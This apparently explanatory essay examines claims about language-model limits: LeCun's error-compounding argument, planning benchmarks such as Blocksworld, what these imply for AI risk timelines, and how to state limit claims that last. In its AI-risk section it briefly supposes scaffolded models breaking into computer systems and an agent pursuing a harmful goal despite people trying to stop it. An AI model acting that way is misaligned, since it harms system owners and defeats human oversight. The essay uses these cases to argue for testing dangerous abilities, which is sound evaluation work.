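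A commenter called Razied, quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, makes a similar point about chess. If a model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, its next moves depend on that false statement. Razied thought training could fix this only with an enormous collection of models' mistakes and corrections, which was unlikely ever to exist. Reinforcement learning methods such as SCoRe have since provided another way, by training a model to correct mistakes it generates itself.

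LeCun's formula therefore doesn't show that long answers must fail. He has other objections to language models, according to The Decoder, such as that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. Better error correction doesn't answer that objection.

### What follows for AI risk

Some people cite the limits of language models as a reason to think dangerous AI is far off. *General Reasoning in LLMs* argues that if language models are fundamentally incapable of some kinds of reasoning, and neither greater scale nor scaffolding solves the problem, then dangerous AGI requires at least one more significant breakthrough. An earlier post in the same series, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, used planning failures as evidence for such a limit. After the o1 results, the post added a note that those results should count significantly in favour of general reasoning.

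Even if a breakthrough is necessary, it may not be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* asks how much of a new paradigm AI would need, and lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the milestones that led to current models. Kambhampati and colleagues published their position paper in the same year that OpenAI released o1, which was still a language model but overturned much of their evidence.

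Deployed systems may be harmful even when the bare model is weak, because users put models in scaffolds. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of three. If failed attempts go unnoticed and the scaffold can tell when one has worked, the low success rate offers little protection. Poor planning can also cause harm. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that agents that can act but can't plan are likely to have unpleasant consequences.

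Past absorption also doesn't show that developers will soon produce dangerous general agents. Classical planning problems such as Blocksworld have one agent, complete information and actions whose effects are certain. An agent pursuing a harmful goal in the world would have to deal with missing information and people trying to stop it, and would rarely have a program like VAL to check its plans. A model's success at Blocksworld is weak evidence that it could do this.

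Evaluators therefore learn more by testing the deployed system for a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network, than by arguing about whether language models can plan.

### How to write a limit claim that lasts

A claim about a model's limits stays true when better models appear if it fills in the four missing details and states what counts as success. For example, Corrêa and colleagues found that in 2025 GPT-5 solved 152 of 360 new planning tasks with random names, with a single attempt at each and no tools.

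The result only measures how GPT-5 performed with the interface and budget it was given. To show a limit of GPT-5 itself, researchers would have to test it with other suitable interfaces and larger budgets and find that it still failed. To make a forecast about language models, they would also need to specify a deadline and a result that would prove them wrong. For example, they might predict that no model will solve more than 320 such tasks under the same conditions before 2029.

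A claim about a whole kind of task also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which models fail. Debnath and colleagues tested several such measures for planning. The best was an older method that estimates the length of a plan as if actions never undid anything. In three kinds of problem, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the lengths of the shortest solutions, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Because the method ignores names, researchers could use it to generate new problems of equal difficulty and check whether an old claim still held.
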